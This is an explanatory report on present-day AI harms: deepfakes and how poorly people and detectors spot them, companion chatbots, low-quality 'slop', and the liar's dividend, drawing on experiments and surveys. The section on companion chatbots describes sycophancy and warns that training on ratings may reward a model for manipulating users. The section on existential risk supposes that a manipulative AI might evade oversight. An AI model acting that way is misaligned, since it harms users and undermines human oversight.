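# Harms of Current AI Systems Short of Existential Risk: Synthetic Media, Companion Chatbots and Low-Quality Generated Content

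## What are these harms, and why are they called non-existential?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Since the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have come to use it routinely to follow the news, pass the time and talk over their troubles, and researchers, regulators and charities have begun to document the resulting harms. This report covers three: realistic generated footage that makes real evidence easier to doubt, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, and low-quality generated material that fills feeds and search results. People who study AI risk call these harms non-existential because none of them directly threatens humanity's survival.

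The systems behind all three learn in broadly the same way. A developer builds a neural network, a program with many layers of simple connected units, and feeds it a very large collection of examples such as web pages, photographs or recorded speech. When the network's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that after many adjustments the network has learned patterns that no programmer wrote down and can produce new material in the style of the examples. Because this training rewards resemblance to the examples, the network can depict an event that never happened as easily and convincingly as a real one.

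### Synthetic media, companion chatbots and slop

Synthetic media means images, audio or video that a generative model has made or substantially altered. A British example from November 2026 is a video of residents hanging England flags from their balconies, supposedly after a housing agency told a pensioner to take his down. The fact-checking charity Full Fact concluded in *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026) that the clip was made with AI tools, citing misdrawn St George's crosses and glitches in the sound.

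A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely depicts a real person or event and looks or sounds authentic. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) describes a generated clip of water destroying a village street, which an X account posted on 26 August 2026, the day floods struck Nepal. Clips like this mislead the people who believe them. They may also help people who falsely call real evidence fake, because a public that knows video can be faked may believe the claim. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. One available remedy is the provenance record, signed data attached to a file that describes how its maker produced and edited it.

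A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use, or a company sells, for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes current products such as Nika AI, where the companion writes a journal entry once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. The entry recounts the conversation and describes the companion's "feelings" about it. Replika, a better-known app, offers users "friendship" or a "relationship" and can show the companion in their room through augmented reality.

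The words "people use" in that definition matter because general assistants can become emotionally important to their users, and companion apps also give practical information. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) therefore distinguishes companions by their relational purpose. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this definition is slightly broader than New York's, because New York's 2025 law also refers to whether a chatbot retains a user's history or starts conversations unprompted. Any estimate of how many people have an AI companion will depend on whether it includes those who confide in a general assistant.

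Much of the worry about companion chatbots is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interests. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may reward a model for manipulating the people it talks to.

Slop is low-quality generated content published in bulk with little human effort or checking. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces the word to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. It later meant animal feed, and in the 2010s users of anonymous forums applied it to films they thought lazy and formulaic. Robot battles were a typical example of slop in November 2026. *Prebunk* (Lead Stories, 2026) collects ten-second clips from YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and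 Instagram in which imaginary machines attack each other with saws and flame-throwers, in an arena that resembles the set of a real television contest. One clip came from an India-based YouTube channel called Robot Battle Usa.

The robot clips fit the marks of typical slop that Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Slop Matters*. They have a superficial competence that would once have taken real skill, they take far less effort to make than the same footage would without AI, and anyone can produce them in large numbers. Deception is not one of the marks, and three of the four clips carried some label or notice identifying them as AI-made. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that readers can perceive human-written text as slop, and that plenty of AI text does not read as slop. The number of generated pages is therefore a poor measure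 of how many pages are bad.

Whether slop is a harm at all is debatable. Kommers and colleagues argue that people want more specialised content than human makers can afford to supply, and that critics have often despised popular forms that later generations came to value. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch, but there is now a museum devoted to Rockwell's work. This is a fair reply to those who object to robot battles on grounds of taste, but a weaker one to concerns about slop that people mistake for information, or about the prospect of model collapse, the loss of variety and quality in models that developers train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

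### Common causes, different victims

All three harms stem partly from a steep fall in the cost of production. Kommers and colleagues describe generation as a near-zero-cost way of trying to reach an audience, so it makes sense to publish a thousand clips in the hope that one becomes popular. But content still has to reach people, and distribution often costs more than generation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is one reason to doubt that a large volume of content automatically becomes influential.

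People also often mistake the output for a human's. In one study cited in the same assessment, participants took GPT-4o's text for a person's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has since surpassed it. In another study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

Commercial incentives may contribute to these harms. Li and Banks describe how TikTok rewards creators mainly for virality, with a threshold of 100,000 views in the past thirty days as of August 2026, while YouTube has built Google's video generator Veo 3 into its short-video service. Creators who depend on these payments may find it hard to refuse the cheapest way to earn them. Companion app makers can have much the same incentive as video platforms to keep people using their products, and several studies have found that AI products optimised for engagement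 can foster psychological dependence.

These harms affect different people. Few people ask to see a deepfake, and it can harm those who never saw it, such as the person it depicts or a court that later hesitates to trust genuine footage. People who use companion apps choose to do so and often benefit; *A Life of Its Own* cites earlier research in which users reported advice, encouragement and a chance to confide. The harm from these apps falls mainly on the user, who may be a child, and a restriction that protects some users takes away a product that others want.

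With slop, it is harder to tell what people have chosen. Facebook's recommendation algorithm responds to a like or a share by showing more of the same, so someone briefly amused by one cat video gets more of them. Platforms suggest a "Not interested" button to people who want less, but Li and Banks cite research in which such tactics often seem not to work. Any wasted time or worse search results also affect people who never liked or shared slop.

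### What "non-existential" implies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In AI, the standard example is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers loss of control under a separate heading from generated content and the effects of companion apps.

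The term "non-existential" describes a harm's reach and permanence, not its severity for the people affected. Some users have taken their own lives after long interactions with chatbots, in cases that investigators were still examining when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published. These deaths could not be more serious for the people concerned, but they did not threaten humanity's survival. A harm could affect nearly everyone who uses the internet and still be non-existential if societies could recover from it.

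That proviso is a judgement, and someone who thinks the loss of shared evidence is irreversible would dispute it. These harms could also contribute indirectly to existential risk. A public that cannot agree on what is real may cope badly with larger dangers, and an AI system capable of manipulating people might use that ability to evade oversight. Calling these harms non-existential does not rule out such links, nor does it settle the dispute over whether attention to present harms draws attention away from extinction.

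This report covers diffuse damage to social life and to the information environment, meaning the news, posts, pages and search results from which the public forms its beliefs. It leaves out some grave harms from the same tools, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes, which injure particular victims whom the police can in principle identify. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, and many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) gives an estimate, modelled on household surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children were the subjects of sexual deepfakes within a single year.

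### How to read the evidence

Diffuse damage is hard to measure, and claims about it often confuse different quantities, such as prevalence and exposure. Prevalence is the share of a defined set of items that is AI-generated, such as all videos uploaded to a site last month. Exposure is how much of that material people see. The two can differ greatly. Li and Banks open with a one-minute generated melodrama about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a richer one, which had drawn 186.5 million views. The video added a lot to exposure but, as a single file, practically nothing to prevalence. A million generated clips that nobody opens would raise prevalence without adding to exposure.

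An effect is a change in what people believe, feel or do because of what they saw, and a large audience does not show that one occurred. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, covers 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The analysts judged that 46 of them (41.1%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, and that the other 66 had little or none. The views measure exposure, while the 41.1% is an expert judgement about potential effects, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of actual ones. The items are also a snapshot rather than a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate prevalence.

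It is also hard to show that a product caused an effect. Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people. The chatbots may have made them lonely, they may have turned to chatbots because they were lonely, or something else, such as a bereavement, may have led to both. Researchers cannot tell which from the correlation alone. In a randomised trial, they can assign people by chance to, say, a month of daily chatbot use or a month without it, so that the groups start out alike on average. They can then attribute any later difference larger than chance would produce to the chatbot use. But such trials are usually artificial. A month with volunteers reveals little about three years of use by someone in distress, and an average can hide a small group whom the product harms badly.

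A trial's result is always a comparison, so interpreting it requires knowing what the comparison was. In one experiment on trivia questions, conversation with an AI system shifted people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, while conversation with another person shifted them by 9. The AI's effect beyond ordinary human persuasion was therefore 8 points.

Studies of loneliness, trust or mood use many different scales, so researchers often state an effect as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between people. If scores on a loneliness questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. It does not mean that the person became 20% lonelier. Most people would hardly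 notice a change of that size, but it could still matter across the tens of millions who use companion apps.

Two numbers describe how well a detector separates generated items from human-made ones. Sensitivity is the share of generated items it catches, and specificity is the share of human-made items it correctly clears. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 20 of the 1,000 videos it checks are generated. It catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 98 of the 980 genuine videos, so more than four in five of its 116 alarms are false. That share rises as generated videos become rarer. A detector's score for a single clip is a different measure. An online tool rated the Nepal flood video 97.2% likely to be AI-generated, but without the tool's specificity nobody can tell how often it gives genuine footage a similar score. Lead Stories also pointed to visible glitches in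 the clip.

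## Can people or software still tell generated media from real?

Lead Stories debunked the Nepal flood clip by pointing to visible glitches and running a detector. Neither method works as well on recent generators as it did on older ones. In a test from September 2026, viewers missed nearly half of the synthetic clips of people speaking, and most of the detectors did little better than chance.

### The older experiments

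People were already poor at telling generated media from real before the current generators arrived. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers in which 86,155 participants tried to identify high-quality deepfakes. The preprint, *As good as chance*, puts overall accuracy at 55.5%, with an uncertainty range of 48.9% to 62.1%. That range includes 50%, the score expected from guessing, so the pooled data do not show that people did better than chance. Accuracy was 53.2% for images, 57.3% for video and 62.1% for audio, though the audio figure rests on only eight results. A separate calculation put the chance of recognising a deepfake as fake at 39%, so participants usually took the fakes for real. Help from software, practice with feedback and deliberate exaggeration of the fakes' features raised accuracy to about 65%.

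These averages combine easy tests with hard ones. *Is this real?*, a paper from January 2026, cites earlier video studies with accuracies from 58% to 89%. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants who watched deepfakes of presidents with the sound on recognised 87% of them in one experiment. In another, where text-to-speech software supplied the voice, participants recognised 72%.

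Many older deepfakes were face swaps, which alter part of a real recording. Current text-to-video models generate the whole scene, so viewers can no longer look for a mismatch between a face and the footage around it. Still images have also become harder to identify. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that American adults recognise about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 people were right 54% of the time when judging a mixture of real photographs and Midjourney images chosen to be difficult. Some generated faces look more authentic than photographs of real people, and *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (University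 of Florida, 2026) reports that this effect is stronger in older adults.

### What viewers can still see

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested videos of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, a format that would be especially useful for disinformation. They collected 271 real clips and had a language model describe each one from four of its frames. Seven video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, produced 2,420 synthetic clips from those descriptions. Some generators also received the first frame of the real clip. Each fake resembles a real clip in speaker, setting and lighting, so viewers cannot pick it out by its subject.

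An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. In each session they judged 30 muted five-second clips, ten from DF26 (five real and five synthetic) and 20 from two older collections. They could replay each clip up to ten times. Viewers called the synthetic DF26 clips fake in 52.6% of judgments and the real ones real in 76.0%, which gives an overall accuracy of about 64% because there were equal numbers of each. The counts for individual generators add up to a slightly lower detection rate for synthetic clips, 588 out of 1,151, or 51.1%.

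Viewers in this test did better than guessing. They called 52.6% of the synthetic clips fake, compared with 24.0% of the real ones. If they could not tell the difference, the two rates would be the same, so the baseline for the 52.6% is 24.0%, not the 50% of a coin toss. Detection varied by generator. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those that the open model LTX 2.3 generated from a real first frame. Shykula and colleagues point out that the LTX rate is about what one would expect if those clips looked no different from real footage.

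The same volunteers caught more of the fakes in older collections, 74.5% in CelebDF++ and 69.8% in DeepSpeak v2. They accepted real clips at nearly the same rate as in DF26, which suggests that the new fakes were harder to detect, not that the volunteers had become more trusting. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found similar weaknesses in *Synthetic Realities*, which tested 87 viewers on a wider range of subjects. Those viewers caught 43% of text-to-video clips and accepted 64% of real ones, but mistook slightly more than half of the real nature footage for AI.

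Both experiments removed the sound, but a viewer at home would usually have it, along with a caption and the account name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fakes combining video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone. But people scrolling through a feed are rarely asked to check each clip for signs of AI.

Footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies is an obvious target for forgers. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine generators the opening frames of real clips, with written descriptions, and had it generate what happened next. Someone could do the same with a genuine news photograph. Twenty student reviewers then judged 16,038 generated clips and 1,812 real ones, with three reviewers per clip. They recognised the generated clips in 60.3% of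 judgments and wrongly called real clips generated in 22.8%. Reviewers varied widely; one accepted only 13.7% of the real clips as real, and another accepted 93.3%.

All three reviewers judged 1,080 of the generated clips to be real. Two more reviewers then examined those clips, and both also judged 633 of them real. That is 4% of the full set, but the share was about 10% for clips from Seedance 2.0 and 9% for those from Kling. A forger needs only one convincing video and can choose the best generator and discard the failures, so the 633 clips matter more for judging that threat than the average reviewer's score.

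### Why detectors fail on new generators

A detector gives each clip a score for how likely it is to be synthetic. Researchers usually summarise its performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and one no better than chance has 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to give real clips higher scores than fakes. AUROC does not depend on how common fakes are, so when fakes are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still be wrong about most of the clips it flags.

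Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces published in 2019. Their AUROCs ranged from 75.6% to 94.3% on CelebDF++, but from 44.0% to 69.7% on DF26. DFD-FCG, the best detector on CelebDF++, dropped from 94.3% to 49.8%. Liang and colleagues found a similar drop on crisis footage. The seven conventional detectors they ran had AUROCs between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier collections, but averaged between 43.9% and 57.3% on the crisis clips, depending on the generator.

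The main reason is that a detector, usually a neural network, learns whatever distinguishes the real from the fake items in its training data, including traces peculiar to the generators that made the fakes. A new generator may leave different traces. In *Warning*, a 2023 study of cloned speech, detectors had an AUROC of 100% on the kind of data they had learned from but about 25% on unfamiliar data, where they often misclassified real voices as fake. Human listeners scored about 74%.

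A retraining experiment in *DF26* supports this explanation. Retraining the best detector on clips from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, raised its AUROC on Veo 3.1 from 76.6% to 95.6%, even though it had never been trained on Veo clips, and on Grok Imagine from 66.5% to 96.8%. So the clips contain usable traces, and old training data causes much of the failure. But performance on Kling 3.0 did not improve, and retraining on LTX instead of HunyuanVideo lowered the average score. Developers can keep detectors current to some extent, but they can't reliably predict which examples will prepare a detector for the next generator.

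Detectors sometimes learn features that are unrelated to the picture. Skyra, a language model adapted to judge whether video is real or fake, receives frames labelled with their times. Liang and colleagues found that it was far more likely to call a clip fake if the last label was exactly 5.00 seconds. When they replaced the times with frame numbers and left the images unchanged, the gap between five-second clips and the rest almost vanished, and one version's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. Skyra probably learned to use the label because a five-second ending correlated with whether a clip was real or fake in the data released with the model.

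Even a detector that has learned genuine traces may miss them in shared copies, because platforms compress video by discarding fine detail, which can include the traces. To imitate sharing, the same team re-encoded clips, halved their resolution, reduced them to eight frames a second and added a news-style badge. Five versions of detectors adapted from language models caught an average of 46.0% of the original generated clips. Re-encoding alone cut this to 29.9%. Adding only the badge to the re-encoded clips cut it to 14.0%, although the badge did not alter the scene beneath it, and all the changes together cut it to 1.4%.

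Investigators meet the same problems in practice. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe cases from a rapid-response service that the human rights organisation WITNESS runs for journalists and fact-checkers. Its detectors gave inconclusive results on a low-resolution clip of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky. A video of strikes in Tehran was a recording of security footage playing on another screen. Re-recording strips out metadata and so would also remove any provenance record. Many detectors look for faces, so they are of little use for explosions and fires. Detectors can also produce false positives. In Georgia, one flagged a video offered as evidence in proceedings against protesters because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it.

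### Combining people and software

The LTX clips that people could not distinguish from real footage were among the easier ones for software to detect, and three of the detectors achieved AUROCs of about 80% or more on them. This suggests that people and software rely on different cues, and that using both might work better than using either alone.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on a standard benchmark, DF40, and a new collection of phone videos of volunteers doing ordinary things at home, such as drinking coffee. Individual people beat individual detectors by 74.3% to 61.0% on DF40 and by 78.4% to 53.7% on the home videos. The researchers then combined about six people's ratings of each video, giving more weight to people who were accurate on other videos,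 and averaged the result with the detectors' combined verdict.

| Accuracy | DF40 | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Group of people | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Group of detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors together | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Most of the improvement came from asking several people. Adding software raised accuracy by another five points on DF40 but not at all on the home videos, where the detectors were weak. On both sets, the mixed teams made no confident errors, which the study defines as estimates more than 0.7 away from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The human groups made such errors on 1.9% of DF40 videos and 1.0% of home videos, mostly by accepting deepfakes as real. The software's few confident errors were all real videos rated as fake.

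No video produced a confident error in both the human and software groups, but such errors were rare. In a sample of 1,000 DF40 videos, the human group made 19 and the software group made one, so they probably would not have overlapped even if the two kinds of error were unrelated. This lack of overlap is still enough for averaging the two groups' judgments to help. It is less clear that the benefit would carry over to the newest generators, since the home-video deepfakes were face swaps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 34.3% of the 633 crisis clips that fooled five reviewers, compared with 49.9% of a similar mixture of clips from the same generators, so the videos that deceived people were also harder for that model.

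### What happens when most clips are real

Experiments usually contain equal numbers of fake and real items. Where fakes are rarer, most of the items that viewers call fake can be real, as in the earlier detector example. Suppose a group of people watch 1,000 clips, 100 of them synthetic, and judge them as accurately as the volunteers judged DF26. They would call about 53 of the 100 synthetic clips fake (52.6%), along with 216 of the 900 real ones (24.0%). Only about 20% of the 269 clips they called fake would be synthetic.

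| Share of clips that are synthetic | Synthetic clips called fake, per 1,000 seen | Real clips called fake, per 1,000 seen | Share of "fake" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 238 | 2% |
| 10% | 53 | 216 | 20% |
| 50% | 263 | 120 | 69% |

Which row applies depends on what people are watching. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, though "fake" need not mean AI-generated. A feed of family videos will have far fewer fakes than one full of celebrity scandals. The DF26 volunteers did not know that half the clips were fake, yet their verdicts tended to divide about evenly, so they might also make fewer accusations where fakes seemed rare.

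This is a problem for campaigns that only tell people to be more suspicious. Suppose a warning led viewers to call 70% of synthetic clips fake instead of 52.6%, but also 40% of real clips instead of 24%. If 10% of clips were synthetic, then for every 1,000 clips viewers would catch 17 more fakes but reject 144 more real clips, and the share of their "fake" judgments that were right would fall to about 16%. For half of those judgments to be right, viewers who still caught 52.6% of the fakes would have to call fewer than 6% of real clips fake. A warning helps only if it makes people better at telling the two apart, for instance by getting them to check where a clip came from. At DF26 levels of skill, a viewer's hunch that a clip is fake raises the probability that it is fake from 10% to 20%, which may justify looking for the source but not dismissing the clip.

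## Does generated media make people distrust real evidence and real news?

Besides making people believe fakes, synthetic media might lead them to dismiss genuine evidence, or to trust all news less, including news from reliable outlets. Either could happen even if no fake ever deceived anyone. The volunteers who judged the DF26 clips called 24% of the real ones fake, although nobody had given them a reason to doubt any particular clip. Outside a laboratory, a person embarrassed by a clip has a strong motive to give people such a reason. The two effects need separate evidence, because how people treat one recording in an experiment reveals little about how much they trust newspapers in a survey, and vice versa.

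### Why genuine footage loses force

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, describes the mechanism exactly. It multiplies the initial odds that an event happened by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the evidence would appear if the event happened divided by the probability that it would appear if the event did not.

odds after the video = odds before × P(video if it happened) ÷ P(video if it did not)

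Suppose a viewer thinks a minister is equally likely to have taken a bribe or not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then a video appears that shows the minister taking the money. The chance of such a video appearing is 0.9 if the minister took the bribe and 0.01 if not. The ratio of these chances is 90, so the odds become 90 to 1, and the viewer's confidence that the minister took the bribe rises to about 99%. Now suppose cheap, convincing generators raise the chance of a false video from 0.01 to 0.3. The ratio drops to 3, and the same video raises the viewer's confidence to only 75%, even if it is genuine.

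The result also depends on what the viewer thought beforehand.

| Belief before the video | Belief after it, if the chance of a false video is 0.01 | Belief after it, if the chance is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 25% |
| 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 96% |

Suppose a politician's supporter puts the chance that the politician took a bribe at 10%, and an opponent puts it at 90%. If false videos are rare, footage of the bribe can bring both above 90%. If they are common, the same footage brings the supporter only to 25% and the opponent to 96%, though neither has reasoned badly. Some of the apparent bias of partisans who reject damaging footage may therefore come from what they believed before seeing it.

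The 0.3 is the chance that a convincing false video of this particular event would appear, not the share of online video that is fake. It depends on motive as well as technology, since forgers have more reason to fake a president than a village councillor. Further evidence can make up for weaker footage. Four independent recordings, each with a ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 81, which brings belief back to about 99%. But a forger who can generate one convincing angle may be able to generate four, so this works only if the recordings come from sources that could not have colluded.

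The minister can also call the video a deepfake. By the same rule, this should lower a viewer's confidence that the video is real only if innocent ministers say it more often than guilty ones. If 95% of innocent ministers and 90% of guilty ones would say it, the viewer's confidence should fall from 75% to 74%. This viewer would have already discounted the footage before the minister spoke. If false denials have large effects in practice, people are either treating them as more informative than they are or rewarding the politician for something else.

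### What a false denial earns

*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) introduced the term "liar's dividend", but the tactic of calling real evidence fake is older than convincing deepfakes. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. The same year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them.

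Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, modelled two kinds of false denial on statements like these. In the first, which they call informational uncertainty, a politician says that nobody can know what is true amid so much misinformation. In the second, oppositional rallying, the politician accuses political enemies of inventing the story and asks supporters to unite against them. They tested both in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw one of four real scandals over insensitive or embarrassing remarks, each made by a different politician who was no longer active in politics. Two were Democrats and two were Republicans. In four of the experiments, some participants then read a false denial the researchers had written for the politician, while others saw no response. All participants rated how willing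 they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

In two of the experiments, one a replication of the other, half the participants watched the clip and half read a transcript. The table gives the change in support compared with no response, in standard deviations.

| Evidence and date | Uncertainty denial | Rallying denial |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
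| Transcript, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

Across all four experiments that compared a denial with silence, the average gain against written evidence was 0.17 standard deviations for uncertainty and 0.21 for rallying, both sizeable effects for one short statement. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read the transcript and no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial.

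Schiff and colleagues expected rallying to work mainly within the politician's own party. It raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people of that party, but also by 0.17 among people of the opposing party. Opponents typically moved from strongly refusing support to refusing it less strongly, so the change may not translate into votes.

It is less clear that people believed the denials. Three of the experiments found no reliable drop in belief in the scandal, but participants in them answered a question about "the story", which could have meant either the scandal or the politician's version of it. In the last experiment, participants answered whether the politician really said the offensive words. Belief was 44% without a denial and 35% or 36% with one. Support could also have risen for reasons unrelated to belief, for instance because voters who dislike the press warmed to a politician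 who attacked it.

These results also don't show that deepfakes are to blame. Schiff and colleagues varied the denial, but could not vary whether participants lived in a world full of fakes. In their closest test, 2,996 people read an apology, a plain denial or a denial that blamed misinformation. Blaming misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. Liars may therefore gain little more today than politicians have always gained from flat denials. The researchers note that plain denials may also work better now because the public has heard so much about fakes, and their experiment could not distinguish between these two explanations.

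In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report finding some evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend. They add that some people have little interest in looking for fact-checks or distrust the organisations that publish them. Someone must also establish that the recording is real before a correction can be made, and the inconclusive detector results in the WITNESS cases suggest that this can be difficult.

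### Does video still resist false denials?

The clips and transcripts contained the same words, so the content of the scandals cannot explain why denials mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video closer to direct experience and harder to fake. They also acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the politician denied the story when it was presented as a transcript but called the video a deepfake. The deepfake claim may have sounded less plausible because it implies that someone went to the trouble of making one.

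Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, offer another explanation. Participants had rated half of the videos as somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. To avoid this problem, Grohmann and colleagues showed German participants genuine clips of two American state politicians, the Texas Republican Dade Phelan and the Connecticut Democrat Robin Comey, slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk, and then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

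The false claim made people more suspicious of the footage. They rated the clips from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. Phelan's clip averaged 5.21 after the false claim and 4.09 after the apology. Comey's averaged 4.12 and 3.32, so his viewers were roughly undecided after the false claim. Ratings of leadership ability, also out of seven, were more than a point higher for both politicians after the false claim than after the apology.

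This contradicts the earlier result for video less directly than it seems to. Schiff and colleagues compared lying with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the footage is real. Part of the gap in leadership ratings is probably a penalty for confessing. Consistent with that, only 0.20 points of the average 1.22-point difference came through the belief that the video was manipulated. The sample was also small, with 182 people, nearly two thirds of them students, who were judging foreign politicians.

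The video exception may already have been weakening in November 2022, when the rallying denial raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since February 2021. Greater awareness could explain the change, but the later experiment also used a different survey platform and took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger.

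The exception now looks narrower than it did in 2021. People will at least consider a false claim that unfamiliar footage of a stranger is a deepfake. Neither team tested such claims using a serving politician and that politician's own voters, and both ran their experiments before the generators in DF26 were available. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports that realistic AI videos disrupt confidence in authentic ones, which should make a false denial easier to accept.

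If the public comes to find video less convincing, some honest people will benefit as well as liars. When video is so convincing that false denials fail, true denials may fail too, and a politician framed by a deepfake will struggle to clear their name. Schiff and colleagues call this the lack of a "truth-teller's dividend".

### Loyalty and false denials in Sudan

In ordinary life, people often hear denials from someone they already admire or despise. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines how X users reacted to real and alleged deepfakes during Sudan's war, which began in April 2023. The army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, is fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo (Hemedti). AI-made disinformation was still scarce in Sudanese feeds at the time of the study, but people were already dismissing genuine recordings as AI.

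In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him talking with other political figures was AI-generated. Mohamed coded 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it and 1.9% trusted it. The most common theme in the distrustful comments, at 35.2%, was disbelief that AI could have made the recording. Commenters mentioned overlapping voices, local jargon and inside jokes. Another 5.5% of the themes were about Ardol being unimportant, and one commenter told him he was nobody and so not worth faking. Both themes are informal versions of the Bayesian argument, because they give reasons why a fake recording was unlikely to exist. The doubt about AI's ability has weakened as a reason since 2023 because voice cloning has improved.

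Reactions to an actual fake were less reassuring, because many of the reasons commenters gave for distrusting it would apply equally to a genuine recording. In March 2024 the presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording that he said was of al-Burhan talking to a deputy, and accused the general of ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. Of 106 popular comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. But signs of AI accounted for only 10.3% of the themes in the distrustful comments, compared with 37% for distrust of the source and 15.1% for support of al-Burhan or his side. A further 16.4% of the themes came from people who accepted the recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say.

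The rumour of Hemedti's death shows how people who want a false claim to be true can dismiss real evidence against it. Early in the war, supporters of the army said that he was dead and that any footage of him alive was AI-generated. Other versions involved a twin or a humanoid robot. Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead, only 52.6% believed the video was real, while the rest distrusted it or were unsure. Ardol used the rumour in his own defence, saying that it was now easy to imitate the voices of the dead.

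Mohamed attributes these reactions mainly to motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. That fits the contrast between the two cases, since many commenters disliked Ardol, while the army's supporters had reason to welcome a rumour that their enemy Hemedti was dead. But someone who had heard from prominent politicians that Hemedti was dead also had a reason, however poor, to doubt a video of him. The comments don't show whether people doubted it out of wishful thinking or because they already believed he was dead. Mohamed also used only the most popular replies to two posts and removed those containing profanity, so the percentages do not describe Sudanese opinion as a whole.

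### Trust in news as a whole

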